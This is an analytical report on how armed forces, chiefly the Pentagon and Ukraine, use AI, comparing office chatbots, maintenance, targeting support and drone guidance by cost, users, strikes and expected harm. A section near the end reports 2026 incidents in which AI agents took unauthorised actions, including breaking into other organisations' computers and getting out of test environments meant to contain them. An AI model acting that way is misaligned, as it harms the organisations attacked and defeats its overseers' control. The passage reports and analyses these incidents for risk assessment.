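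Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, described the group in terms closer to AI, calling it a "pathfinder" that was testing different systems and orchestration tools, the software that coordinates several drones (Breaking Defense, 2026). But DefenseScoop quotes an official who said that the $70 billion requested for drones and counter-drone weapons was "all going into existing systems". Bloomberg Government reports the same request as $75 billion.

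Some of the shift towards drones is more than bookkeeping. KJZZ reports that Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September 2026.

It is unclear how much of the DAWG request would pay for AI. In Ukraine, a guidance module costing $50 to $300 on a $400 drone is 11% to 43% of the combined price. The share would be lower for large aircraft, and lower still once training and repairs are included. AI would account for about $5.5 billion of the DAWG request at a 10% share and about $550 million at 1%. At about 1.5%, it would equal the $800 million ceiling of the LLM contracts. However, this comparison sets a single year's request against a contract limit, and it leaves out what the Pentagon spends on computers to run its chatbots.

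The budget request doesn't give a separate figure for enterprise AI that could be compared with drone spending. DefenseScoop lists AI and data infrastructure among the request's presidential priorities, alongside the Golden Dome missile shield, the Drone Dominance programme and support for defence manufacturers. Even an exact amount for data infrastructure would not show what AI for office work costs, because the same networks and data centres can support both a chatbot and a targeting program.

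Older figures come closer to measuring AI alone. The Pentagon requested $841 million for AI in fiscal 2021 and $874 million in fiscal 2022, though officials told GAO that these requests did not cover all its AI investments. The defence act for fiscal 2021 provided $250 million for Project Maven, almost as much as the Joint AI Center's budget of $278 million. The center committed about $50 million to Smart Sensor. Intelligence and targeting were therefore prominent in the AI spending that officials could identify that year.

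Such figures leave out much of the AI in weapons. The department's rules for reporting technology budgets exempt projects embedded in weapon systems because they are hard to identify in the budget. Software totals therefore probably understate spending on AI in weapons, while drone totals overstate it. The Pentagon has also never passed an audit (Fortune, 2026), so the accounts behind both totals are weak.

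The claim that most of the money goes to the back office is clearly wrong under the broad definition, which counts the whole drone, and nobody has published figures that would support it under the narrow one, which counts only the software.

### Strikes

Counting by strikes excludes support work, even when a strike depended on it. An aircraft may fly only because a model warned of a failing pump, but the strike is counted only for the software that proposed the target or steered the bomb.

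Counted by strikes, the leading function is either targeting support or terminal guidance. The American campaign in Iran, planned with Maven, averaged roughly 10,300 targets per 30 days. Ukraine reported 105,800 successful drone strikes in January. If 1% of them used AI guidance, the tenfold rise that its defence ministry reports would bring the monthly number to about 10,600, almost level with the American figure. A January share well above 1% would put terminal guidance far ahead.

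The two counts measure different things, because one American target may require several strikes, while a Ukrainian strike may be one small drone hitting one truck. Maven also ranked many sites that people had already identified.

Fully autonomous weapons do not lead when counted by strikes either, because there is no well-documented series of strikes in which they chose the targets. The strike figures still contradict the claim that military AI is mostly office work.

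### How one army can have several leaders

The leading function can differ by measure even when every figure is accurate. For example, an imaginary army might have one chatbot, a separate maintenance model for each of six vehicle types, two image detectors, one targeting program and 20,000 small drones with terminal guidance.

| Function | Projects | Users | Yearly cost | Strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
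| Maintenance and supply | 6 | 900 | $9 million | 0 |
| Office work | 1 | 50,000 | $10 million | 0 |
| Intelligence analysis | 2 | 300 | $13 million | 0 |
| Targeting support | 1 | 60 | $5 million | 400 |
| Weapons | 1 | None recorded | $14 million | 15,000 |

Maintenance has the most projects, office work has the most users, and weapons cost the most and account for the most strikes. The chatbot counts as one project but has 50,000 users. The records list no users for the guidance chips, which the army books as part of a hardware purchase.

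Small changes in how projects and costs are counted can change which function leads. If the army merges its six maintenance models into one programme, intelligence analysis has the most projects, even though the software is the same. Each drone costs $700, including $300 for the guidance module. If accountants count only the modules, the cost of AI in weapons drops from $14 million to $6 million, and intelligence analysis becomes the most expensive function.

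Targeting support does not lead by any of these measures. It has only 60 users, compared with 50,000 people writing memos, but they handle an average of almost seven strikes each per year.

Adding the measures together would not help, because the army would first have to decide how many people using AI to write memos should count as much as one strike. A ranking is useful only for the question it was designed to answer. For example, user counts can help the army plan training, while spending figures show what it gives up to buy AI.

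### Other armed forces

Ukraine is the clearest exception to the American pattern, because its best-documented uses of AI are in weapons. This may partly reflect what each country publishes, since Ukraine releases figures on strikes and drones, while the Pentagon publicises how many people use its chatbots. Ukrainian officers may also use chatbots every day without any ministry announcing it. The evidence shows that Ukraine regularly uses AI in weapons, but not that more people there use it in weapons than in office work.

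In Israel, the public evidence concerns intelligence and targeting, and much of it comes from officers who spoke to journalists. Officers would be unlikely to give such interviews about logistics software, such as a program that forecasts demand for spare tyres, so leaks overrepresent the deadliest uses, just as log-in counts overrepresent office work.

In Britain, AI seems further along in support work than in weapons. The Ministry of Defence already uses it in procurement, while the army is still testing drone swarms. However, two examples can't establish a ranking.

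The evidence on Russia is again mostly about drones, and a production announcement like the one for the Tyuvik does not show how many units use the weapon. Reports of China's "counter-AI" training are about defending against an enemy's AI, so they give little information about what China uses its own AI for.

The use of AI in Ukraine and Israel disproves the claim that AI stays in the back office of every armed force. The other half of the claim, that most military users of AI work in offices, holds in the United States, but these two cases don't show whether it holds elsewhere. Testing it would require counting weekly users by function in each country, including drone pilots who use AI without logging in.

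## Why support functions usually adopt faster

American office staff took up AI much faster than American drone units did, possibly because the technology suits paperwork better than combat. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) sets out the reasoning for this explanation. Suitability can't be the whole explanation, though, because maintenance is also support work, and the US armed services spent two decades on policies and trials in that area.

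### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb, an economist, and Lindsay, a political scientist, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information from available data. This includes labelling a photograph or translating a sentence, as well as forecasting. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome matters.

Suppose a model gives a fuel pump a 10% chance of failing on its next flight. A mechanic might reasonably leave the pump in place for a training flight but replace it before a rescue mission, when a failure would do far more harm. The prediction is the same in both cases, so someone has to judge how serious a failure would be.

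An air force can decide once how to weigh the consequences of a pump failure, and software can apply that rule to thousands of pumps. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that automation works when people can specify their judgment in advance. An officer deciding whether to attack a truck parked beside a farmhouse has no such rule. Software may identify the truck as probably carrying ammunition, but the officer must still judge how much danger to the family in the farmhouse is acceptable.

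Combining the two factors gives four kinds of task:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Automation has the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting error) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work as a team (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

A weapon with a clear instruction but too little information is risky. It may fire on civilians or friendly troops because it was trained on too few examples to tell them from the enemy.

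Judgment also becomes more valuable as AI makes prediction easier, because decisions require both. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) therefore concluded in *Prediction and Judgment* that armed forces that rely more on AI will also depend more on people.

Lindsay took the argument further in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), using eight conditions for successful machine learning from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Among other things, a suitable task has well-defined inputs and outputs, many past examples and clear feedback, and it doesn't change quickly or depend on common sense. Forecasting a pump failure meets these conditions fairly well, since the inputs are sensor readings and a mechanic can check the forecast by opening the pump. Combat fails most of them. It seems to meet tolerance for error most easily, because commanders accept that some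 bombs will miss, but hostage rescues and nuclear strikes don't meet even that condition.

Lindsay concluded that AI would do best where an armed force already has standard forms, procedures and rules. He considered logistics, administration, personnel and recruitment more promising than lethal drones. GenAI.mil opened two years later and spread quickly through support work of this kind.

### Can LLMs make up for missing data?

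LLMs seem to undermine the table because they can do tasks for which nobody has collected examples. A sergeant can ask for a medal citation without first supplying thousands of old ones, and a planner can ask for three ways to cross a river that no army has crossed. If a general model can make up for missing data, combat may suit AI almost as well as office work.

Lindsay replies that generative AI is still statistical prediction, so it depends on data. The data exist for the sergeant's task because developers trained the model on a huge amount of text, including letters of praise and official prose. For the river crossing, the training text covers bridges and boats, but not where the enemy laid mines last night. Brenner (2026) argues similarly in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* that strategic warning often lacks the data needed to avoid a surprise, because they are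 hard to collect, kept apart by classification or falsified by an enemy.

This reply works if "plentiful data" means data that resemble the present situation. Under that definition, LLMs have moved much office work and some planning into the left-hand column of the table, but they have done much less for tasks that depend on an enemy's latest changes.

The reply is weaker on judgment, which Lindsay calls a "consummately human task". An LLM that condenses 40 reports into one page must omit most of the material, and its selection implies that some facts matter more than others. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing "elements of judgment" deeper into the system.

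A program could also use thousands of a commander's past decisions to predict some of his judgments. This might work for choices he makes every week, such as which vehicles to repair first, but not for ones he has never faced.

Armed forces could test the objection by giving an LLM and a group of officers two sets of planning problems, one similar to published exercises and one in which the enemy uses new methods. Graders would mark the plans without knowing who wrote them. If the LLM did as well compared with the officers on the second set as on the first, that would be evidence against Lindsay's reply.

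### Finished products, cheap mistakes and no enemy

Another advantage of office work is that companies had already built the product. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) points out that the commercial sector develops much of the technology behind military AI. Writing a memo is much the same task in the military as in a company, so the Pentagon could buy chatbots that millions of civilians had already tried. It opened GenAI.mil 54 days after the order to launch it, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026).

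Those 54 days don't include the years companies spent developing the models, and they measure availability rather than regular use. Even so, the Pentagon didn't have to wait for or pay for most of that development. But it can't buy a comparable civilian product for finding missile launchers under camouflage nets.

Mistakes in office work are also usually easy to correct. If 20 out of 1,000 memos contain an error that takes an hour to fix, staff spend 20 hours fixing them. At the same error rate, a weapon would attack the wrong object in 20 out of 1,000 launches, and nobody could undo those attacks.

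The lower the acceptable error rate, the more testing a system needs. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 trials in a row without a failure. If the limit is 0.1%, they need about 3,000. Checking 3,000 chatbot answers at two minutes each takes 100 hours. Firing 3,000 Switchblades, American loitering munitions that Steckler prices at roughly $100,000 each, would cost about $300 million. Simulations can replace many of the firings, but only to the extent that they resemble combat.

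US law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing and evaluation take up 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. The US Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012 under an urgent request. It first flew a year later but was not cleared for operations until 2019.

Office software also gets lighter legal and command review. A clerk can usually check a draft and send it, while pilots seeking permission to fire reported waiting about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

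Support work also faces less deception. Soldiers routinely hide launchers from cameras, but a fuel pump doesn't wear out in ways meant to fool its sensors. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever enemy will try to change the problem.

This advantage may not last. The abstract of a journal article, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Artificial Intelligence Increases the Importance of Humans in War* (2022), predicts that data and judgment will become attractive targets. For example, if an army orders spare parts based on automated forecasts, an enemy could falsify the repair records instead of bombing the depot.

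Finally, an armed force can adopt a chatbot without changing its doctrine (its accepted way of fighting) or its force structure (how it divides people and equipment into units). A clerk who uses a chatbot still sends the same kind of memo to the same officer. Adopting drones requires harder decisions, such as which unit should own them and who keeps them from colliding with helicopters.

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, saw problems with the Army's pairing of Apache attack helicopters and Shadow drones, which began in 2014. The Shadows had previously done mainly reconnaissance for ground brigades. They took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that Apaches could handle, and the pilots were too busy to manage them. Some units deployed without their Shadows, but the Army kept the programme going until 2025.

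### Adoption capacity and the eight barriers

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory offers a broader explanation. As Steckler summarises it, the speed of adoption depends on money and on how much an armed force has to reorganise to use a technology at scale. A cheap technology can therefore spread slowly if thousands of people have to change how they work.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding likewise argues that a state gains little military advantage from inventing a technology if it can't spread its use. This may be especially true of AI. The Modern War Institute observes that the main ideas in AI cross borders freely through publications, open models and the movement of researchers, so the main sources of advantage are computing power, talent and the capacity to adopt the technology.

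Steckler builds on both theories with eight barriers to military AI. He uses autonomous drones as his main case, but most of the barriers affect office software too, often in a weaker form:

| Barrier | Autonomous drone | Office chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | A small aircraft has to carry the computer, sensors and battery | Data centres do the computing, but the model still invents facts |
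| Cultural inertia | Senior officers built their careers on crewed aircraft | Some staff distrust the tool, but they can try it on one memo |
| Bureaucratic processes | Several offices may share responsibility for one purchase | Officials have to approve security and contracts |
| Political obstacles | Lawmakers protect older aircraft and the jobs that depend on them | Disputes with suppliers can remove a model |
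| Industrial challenges | Factories need motors, batteries and chips, many of them from China | Suppliers need enough data centres |
| Testing and evaluation | Testers have to fly and crash real aircraft | Testers can run thousands of prompts |
| Integration | Units need pilots, spare parts, radio frequencies and airspace | Staff need a log-in and some training |
| Oversight | Commanders have to authorise the use of force | The writer checks the draft |

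Steckler expects software to avoid many of the manufacturing problems but not the problem of trust. In 2024, for example, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces in Yemen, the captain of one warship delayed an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

### Why maintenance lagged and targeting didn't

Predictive maintenance lagged for two decades, although it should have spread early because machines produce sensor readings all day, the goal is clear and no enemy interferes.

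One reason is that there was less data than there appeared to be. Records were poor, portable computers were in short supply, and Army aviation officials told GAO that obsolete memory cards might limit how much their aircraft could record. The Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* describes the Pentagon's data sets as vast but fragmented.

The Pentagon may also lack the right to use information about its own equipment. GAO (2025) examined five weapon programmes, including the F-35 fighter and the Virginia-class submarine, to see whether gaps in data rights caused maintenance problems. According to MeriTalk, GAO found that poor management of intellectual property hampers the department's repair and maintenance of its weapons. A manufacturer that controls the technical data can slow a maintenance project even if the aircraft has excellent sensors.

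The work was also hard to reorganise. The number of uniformed maintenance personnel fell by about 29,000 between fiscal years 2007 and 2021, according to GAO. Staff at one site said that recording predictive maintenance separately took time away from more urgent repairs. Officials expected the workload to rise while experienced mechanics learned the method and taught others, and then to fall.

Maintenance complicates Lindsay's claim that established routines help automation. Routines help when software speeds them up, as when a chatbot drafts a standard memo. But predictive maintenance replaces the existing routine, because mechanics have to order a part before the old one breaks, from a supply system designed to exchange broken parts for working ones.

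Every US combatant command now uses the Maven Smart System for targeting support, even though mistakes kill people, enemies hide, and the goals are often disputed. It spread partly because it changed little about who does what. Officers in existing headquarters went through familiar steps faster, and a few central commands could decide to use it without retraining thousands of small units. Because a person approves each strike, Maven also avoids the senior review that US policy requires for autonomous weapons.

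Project Maven spread faster than predictive maintenance but more slowly than GenAI.mil. Maven began in 2017 and took about nine years to reach its present position, while GenAI.mil reached every military service within months.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's table concerns where AI has an advantage over people. It doesn't claim that armed forces will avoid the risky combinations, so Maven's success doesn't refute it either. The table is better at predicting where AI will do harm than where commanders will hesitate to use it. The attack on the school in Minab resembles their example of targeting error, since the aim was clear but the information about the building was years out of date.

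### Ukraine's two-week approvals

Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an uncrewed system. It now takes as little as two weeks, according to Steckler. The speed of weapons testing therefore depends partly on how much risk a government will accept.

War changes that choice because delay also leads to deaths. Suppose a new drone has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it saves ten of the army's soldiers a week. If it doesn't, 20 soldiers die before their units stop using it. Approving it immediately leads to an expected ten deaths. Testing it for 50 weeks first avoids those deaths, but an expected 250 soldiers die whom the drone would have saved. In peacetime the drone would save nobody during those 50 weeks, so testing it first makes sense.

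A Ukrainian soldier described the policy to Steckler: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That works for cheap drones with human pilots, but it would be much more dangerous for a weapon that chose its own targets, because the first sign of trouble might be an attack on a bus. Ukraine has moved more cautiously with such weapons, and it trained over 50,000 human drone pilots in 2025.

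Even in a war for survival, Ukrainian leaders at first resisted FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they seemed low-tech. The leaders accepted the drones when frontline troops needed them to hold territory.

The United States has also been slow in wartime. Its troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested mine-resistant vehicles, and delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths. Those wars may have put less pressure on the bureaucracy because they did not threaten the country's survival. Moving too fast can also cause losses. The B-29 bomber went into production before testing was complete, and the United States lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire in the Second World War.

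Steckler expects a total war to remove political obstacles first and speed up the bureaucracy soon afterwards, but not to quickly produce missing components or teach a large force to use new equipment. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) also attributes the American lag to institutions rather than technology, and treats Ukraine as a separate wartime system of adoption.

### Data, organisation or wartime pressure

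Five cases allow a rough comparison of the three explanations:

| Case | Data | Change to existing work | Pressure of war | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US office chatbots | Good for general text | Small | Low | Fast |
| US predictive maintenance | Promising, but poor in practice | Large | Low | Slow |
| US targeting support | Mixed | Moderate | Moderate, then high in 2026 | Fairly fast |
| Ukrainian terminal guidance | Mixed because of decoys | Small | Extreme | Fast |
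| US Replicator drones | Adequate for the models bought | Large | Low | Slow |

Wartime pressure can't explain why chatbots spread so quickly. The data available can explain that and much of the delay in maintenance, but not the failure of Replicator, the American programme for cheap autonomous systems. Most of the drones it delivered were Switchblades, which already existed. Two officials involved told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major obstacle. Replicator had no budget of its own, so the services that funded it insisted on their usual contracts. One office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another managed its munition.

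The amount of organisational change required is consistent with the speed of adoption in all five cases. It also helps explain why maintenance data were poor, since better data required buying portable computers, agreeing on common records and negotiating rights with manufacturers. Organisational change therefore seems to be the strongest of the three explanations, while war mainly determines how much disruption leaders will tolerate. Data still limit adoption, because reorganisation can't enable a drone to recognise a type of decoy that is missing from its training data.

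Five cases are too few to settle the matter, and hindsight affects how they are classified, because a change is easily called small once everyone has made it. Before a new system is in use, researchers could avoid this by counting the rules, jobs and budgets it would change. They could then check whether the count predicts how quickly armed forces adopt it.

Civilian research doesn't settle the question either. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) surveys earlier studies that identify data quality as a factor, along with leadership, attitudes to risk and bureaucracy. Such a list can't show which factor matters most, particularly if bad management causes bad data.

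An experiment could test whether poor data or supply rules do more to stop mechanics from acting on maintenance alerts. An air force could divide squadrons with the same aircraft into four groups. The first would get better records and the equipment to copy them, the second would get permission to order parts based on a forecast, the third would get both, and the fourth would get neither. If better records alone led mechanics to act on many more alerts, data would be the main obstacle. If mechanics acted on more alerts only where they could order parts early, the main obstacle would be the supply rules.

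Comparing Ukraine's drone units with its depots and offices could help show how war affects AI adoption, but no public figures seem to allow this. If danger speeds up every kind of adoption, the depots and offices should have taken up AI about as fast as the drone units did. If only the drone units moved quickly, war probably speeds up adoption through the demands of frontline troops.

A deadline set by senior leaders does not guarantee fast adoption, even in office work. In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring rules that aren't required by law, according to War on the Rocks. The strategy also required the department to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of their release. Yet the Pentagon took more than six months after its February agreement with OpenAI to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil.

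If weapons projects now speed up, it will be hard to tell whether the waivers or the war with Iran caused it, because the war began the month after the strategy came out. The best test would be to compare projects that received waivers with similar ones that applied at the same time but were refused, since the war would have affected both.

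## What the distribution means for assessing military AI risk

User counts and adoption rates show where armed forces use AI, but not where its mistakes are likely to kill people. A rough estimate of that danger needs three numbers:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of an uncaught serious error × harm per error

### Expected deaths in an invented month

Suppose the staff of an armed force use office AI 10 million times in a month, about once per working day for 500,000 people, and one use in a million leads to a serious error that nobody catches. Most of these errors waste money, but one in 100 kills one person, perhaps through a faulty safety plan for a rifle range. The expected number of deaths that month is 10,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.01, or 0.1.

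In the same month, targeting software proposes 10,000 targets, close to the American pace in Iran. One proposal in 1,000 is wrong, gets past every reviewer and leads to a strike that kills five people. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 × 0.001 × 5, or 50. Target proposals therefore make up about 0.1% of the uses and cause 99.8% of the expected deaths.

These inputs are guesses, so it matters how far they can change before the result does:

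| Assumptions | Office deaths | Targeting deaths | Targeting's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 50 | 99.8% |
| Targeting errors a tenth as likely | 0.1 | 5 | 98% |
| Office errors 100 times as likely | 10 | 50 | 83% |
| Office errors 100 times as likely and five times as deadly | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Office errors 100 times as likely, targeting errors a tenth as likely | 10 | 5 | 33% |

Targeting remains the larger risk unless several of the guesses are badly wrong in the same direction. That could happen if staff used chatbots mainly for paperwork in which errors are dangerous, such as drug doses or helicopter repair instructions.

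The rate of uncaught targeting errors is the hardest number to measure. If it is one in 1,000, an auditor who rechecked 500 random proposals would have only a 39% chance of finding an error, and would need to recheck about 3,000 to have a 95% chance.

Autonomous weapons could add many expected deaths even if they are rarely used. Suppose the same force launches 100 autonomous loitering munitions a month, and one in every 20 munitions attacks the wrong vehicle and kills two people. That adds ten expected deaths a month, or 0.1 per launch, 20 times the figure for each target proposal. At 500 launches a month, these weapons would cause as many mistaken deaths as targeting support.

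### Missing from the calculation

The calculation gives the total harm from mistakes, including harm that would have happened without AI. Suppose planners without the software would get two targets in 1,000 wrong but could propose only 1,000 a month. Those two mistakes would kill ten people. The software halves the error rate but proposes ten times as many targets, so deaths rise to 50. If the planners would have found 10,000 targets anyway, their mistakes would have killed 100 people, and the software would have saved 50 lives. Steckler writes that AI has significantly increased the speed and scale of American strikes in Iran, which suggests that at least some of those strikes would not have happened without it.

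The calculation also leaves out civilians who die in strikes that go as planned. A commander may know that a family lives beside an ammunition store and attack anyway. Such deaths don't count as errors, but there may be more of them if software makes strikes easier to plan.

Averages also hide correlated failure, in which many errors have one cause. An average of ten wrong strikes a month could mean about ten every month, or none for 99 months and then 1,000 in one month, after an update taught the software to mistake a common type of building for a barracks. The strikes that month would kill 5,000 people. Extra reviewers help less when their mistakes have the same cause. Two reviewers who each miss one wrong target in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent. But if both rely on the same outdated database, as reviewers may have done before the strike on the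 school in Minab, the second may catch almost nothing that the first missed.

Escalation is even harder to include in an estimate of expected deaths. If AI had a one in 100,000 chance each month of setting off a war that killed a million people, that would add ten expected deaths a month. But nobody has a sound basis for choosing one in 100,000 over one in a million, which would add only one.

Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that automated weapons might react too early to a false warning, but they question the common claim that AI will speed up combat and make accidental escalation more likely, because they expect enemies to adapt. An enemy facing good targeting software might hide among civilians or spread disinformation about each strike, which could prolong the war. A slower war isn't necessarily safer. For example, 50 mistaken deaths a month for 40 months would total 2,000, twice as many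 as 200 a month for five months.

Governments have addressed the worst case separately. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that people keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against.

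### Whether alarm about autonomous weapons is premature

Some people in the field take the rarity of fully autonomous weapons as a reason for calm. Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law comes close to this view when he compares his drones to calculators. Much of the evidence for it comes from Steckler, who writes that commentators are fixated on "killer robots", while the vast majority of uncrewed systems in Ukraine are far from autonomous and all of them still need at least one human pilot. But he also warns that carelessly handing lethal decisions to machines could endanger soldiers and make it easier to start a conflict.

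There is a reasonable case for waiting. Diplomats who write rules for weapons that barely exist may ban harmless designs and overlook dangerous ones.

The best reply is that AI weapons may become common before the negotiations end. Steckler himself writes that a total war against an equal opponent would reduce most of the barriers to military AI. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups want action before AI weapons become too common to regulate easily. Activists also say that drones that strike independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not widely.

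If the 100 autonomous launches in the invented month doubled every six months, the monthly total would pass 500 after about 14 months and reach 1,600 after two years, with 160 expected deaths a month. Technical problems could stop such growth early, since a small drone still can't carry a powerful computer. Even so, a government that waits to negotiate until the weapons are common will probably be too late, because armies will already have bought and trained with them.

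The argument for calm also applies only to weapons that choose their own targets, so it doesn't cover the American campaign in Iran, which AI helped to plan.

### Targeting support and the attention it gets

A second group of researchers thinks the debate has focused on too small a part of military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) calls fully autonomous lethal systems "only an edge case" among military AI's many uses. Grand-Clément made a similar point in 2023, when most UN discussion of military AI took place in an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. Her main concern was work done before anyone selects a target, including logistics and training, so her argument only partly supports those who worry about AI in targeting support. She suggested that AI in this earlier work is less visible and less controversial, which makes armed forces more likely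 to adopt it.

Before the autonomous munitions are added, the invented month strongly supports this view. All 50 targeting deaths come from strikes that a person approved, so even a perfectly enforced ban on autonomous weapons would prevent none of them.

Defenders of the campaign against autonomous weapons can reply that its central idea, meaningful human control, also covers rushed targeting. Jungherr and colleagues summarise it as requiring that a person understand what the system is doing, be able to monitor it and step in, and be responsible for the outcome. A reviewer with three minutes per target hardly meets that standard, even if she formally approves every strike.

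Responsibility is especially hard to assign in targeting support because so many people contribute. A clerk enters a building in the database, an analyst vets it, a planner ranks it and a commander approves the strike. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that when judgement is spread this widely, everyone is responsible and no one is. With an autonomous weapon, investigators can at least start with the person who activated it.

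Keeping the treaty talks narrow is also practical. Diplomats need only one sentence to describe a weapon that attacks without approval, but "software that influences targeting" could include a spreadsheet. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules, so adding targeting support to the same talks would probably delay rules on both. It would be better to give targeting support its own rules, starting with the few countries that use it heavily. The critics are right that targeting support has been neglected, but that doesn't justify giving less attention to autonomous weapons.

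### Dangers of support work

AI used in support functions can also do serious damage. Grand-Clément lists several problems with using it for military tasks outside target selection, including poor data, new openings for cyberattacks, overreliance on software and loss of skills among personnel.

Data exposure is the most familiar danger. Suppose a spy gets into the account that a brigade's staff use for their chatbot and finds 3,000 cancelled holidays, an order for desert tyres and a vaccination schedule. Even without a war plan, he can work out roughly where the brigade is going and when. These facts used to be kept in three offices, but the chatbot lets him find them as quickly as a clerk can.

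Dependence on a few suppliers is another risk. The Pentagon discovered during its dispute with Anthropic how hard it was to replace the only LLM connected to Maven. Defense One reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, nevertheless prefers to license software rather than own it, and calls the department "a commercial-first organization". Licensing lets the department use new products without paying for all their development. But a contract dispute, a bankruptcy or a faulty update at one company can then affect every command at once. A second supplier is useful only if staff can switch quickly, which requires their agents and data connections to work with both companies' models.

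An error in shared software can also spread much further than one person's mistake. A clerk who misreads a rule about storing ammunition creates a hazard in one depot, but if staff at 200 depots ask a chatbot about the rule and get the same wrong answer, the hazard may appear in all of them within a week.

Stanley says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, which increases this danger but reduces routine interruptions. If eight independent systems are each down 1% of the time, staff are missing at least one of them almost 8% of the time, but almost never all eight. A single, equally reliable platform would interrupt staff less often, but they would lose everything 1% of the time. An enemy would also have only one system to attack.

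Corrupted supply data may be the hardest of these dangers to notice. In the earlier stock example, the base needed four fuel pumps on average while it waited for a delivery, and it kept seven, which left a 5% chance of running out. If an enemy secretly deleted half the repair records, average demand would appear to be two pumps and a stock of four would seem just as safe, but the real chance of running out would be 37%. Because the forecasting model would still be working properly, someone would have to compare the records with the used pumps in the workshop to discover the problem.

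Supporters of office AI can fairly reply to much of this that paper files also leak, that clerks also misread rules, and that most office mistakes can be corrected. Stanley goes further and says that keeping to the old ways is "the most risky course of action". He gives no measurements to support this, but delay does have drawbacks, especially for a force whose maintenance records are already poor.

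This answer is more convincing in peacetime than in war. If a corrupted forecast leaves an air-defence battery without missiles, people will probably attribute the resulting deaths to the enemy's attack and not to the support software. The invented month therefore understates the danger of support work in a major war. Armed forces also have a strong interest in preventing supply failures, which mainly endanger their own troops and the people they protect, whereas targeting errors mostly kill people on the other side, who have no influence over the software.

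### Agents that exceed their authority

In 2026 AI companies disclosed several incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions, including breaking into other organisations' computers. These incidents are relevant to armed forces because Pentagon staff now build their own office agents.

The incidents show that instructions and supposedly isolated test environments do not always contain a capable agent with access to powerful tools. They don't show how often an ordinary office agent would misbehave, because many of the agents involved were very capable models being tested on their hacking skills, which is quite different from routine work such as summarising meeting minutes. There is no public record of a comparable incident on a military office network, but this is only weak reassurance, since an armed force might keep such an incident secret or fail to notice it.

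Pentagon staff were running about 180,000 agent sessions a week in the spring, so even a low rate of serious unauthorised actions could matter. If one session in a million involved such an action, there would be one about every five or six weeks. At one in 10,000, there would be 18 a week. Nobody has published a rate that would show which figure is closer.

An agent's permissions are probably a better guide to its danger than its official purpose. An agent that can only read files and draft text may mislead its user or disclose information. One that can also send messages, alter stock records or place orders may do harm before anyone reads its work. An office agent with permission to change ammunition records could therefore be more dangerous than an image detector that only draws boxes around objects for an analyst.

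Armed forces can limit an agent's permissions without waiting for better models. They can let the agent prepare an order but require a clerk to send it, and they can keep its log where the agent can't change it. Approving each order takes time, though, and clerks who have to approve hundreds of routine orders a day may start to click without reading. The approval would then offer little protection.

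### Platforms that move between functions

The present distribution of AI may also be a poor guide to the future. Stanley comes closest to making this case, though as a plan rather than a warning. He wants to extend Maven from targeting to supply and budgets, which he calls "horizontal integration", and Defense One reports that he expects "AI in everything" regardless of what the department does. LLMs have moved in the opposite direction, from office products to targeting software.

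A small shift in use from office work to targeting can greatly increase the risk. If 0.1% of the 10 million office uses in the invented month became target proposals, the usage statistics would barely change, but the 10,000 additional proposals would raise expected deaths from about 50 to about 100.

However, moving a product between functions usually takes time and leaves records. Someone has to sign a contract, connect the product to classified data and get approval to run it on a military network. Stanley said the process could take 18 months from a public call for proposals to that approval. Weapons take longer because an army also has to build and test hardware. The distribution in 2026 is therefore a fair guide to the next year or two, but not to the next ten.

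Already approved platforms are the exception. Once Maven holds both target lists and supply records, a planner may be able to combine them without a new contract or security review. Stanley is also trying to shorten every stage of the 18 months. A yearly count of projects would miss most changes to approved platforms. A record of which data each program can read and which actions it can start would reveal those changes much sooner.

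### Rules for weapons and rules for decision support

The most specific rules cover weapons that select their own targets. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review these weapons. Internationally, countries are discussing them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified.

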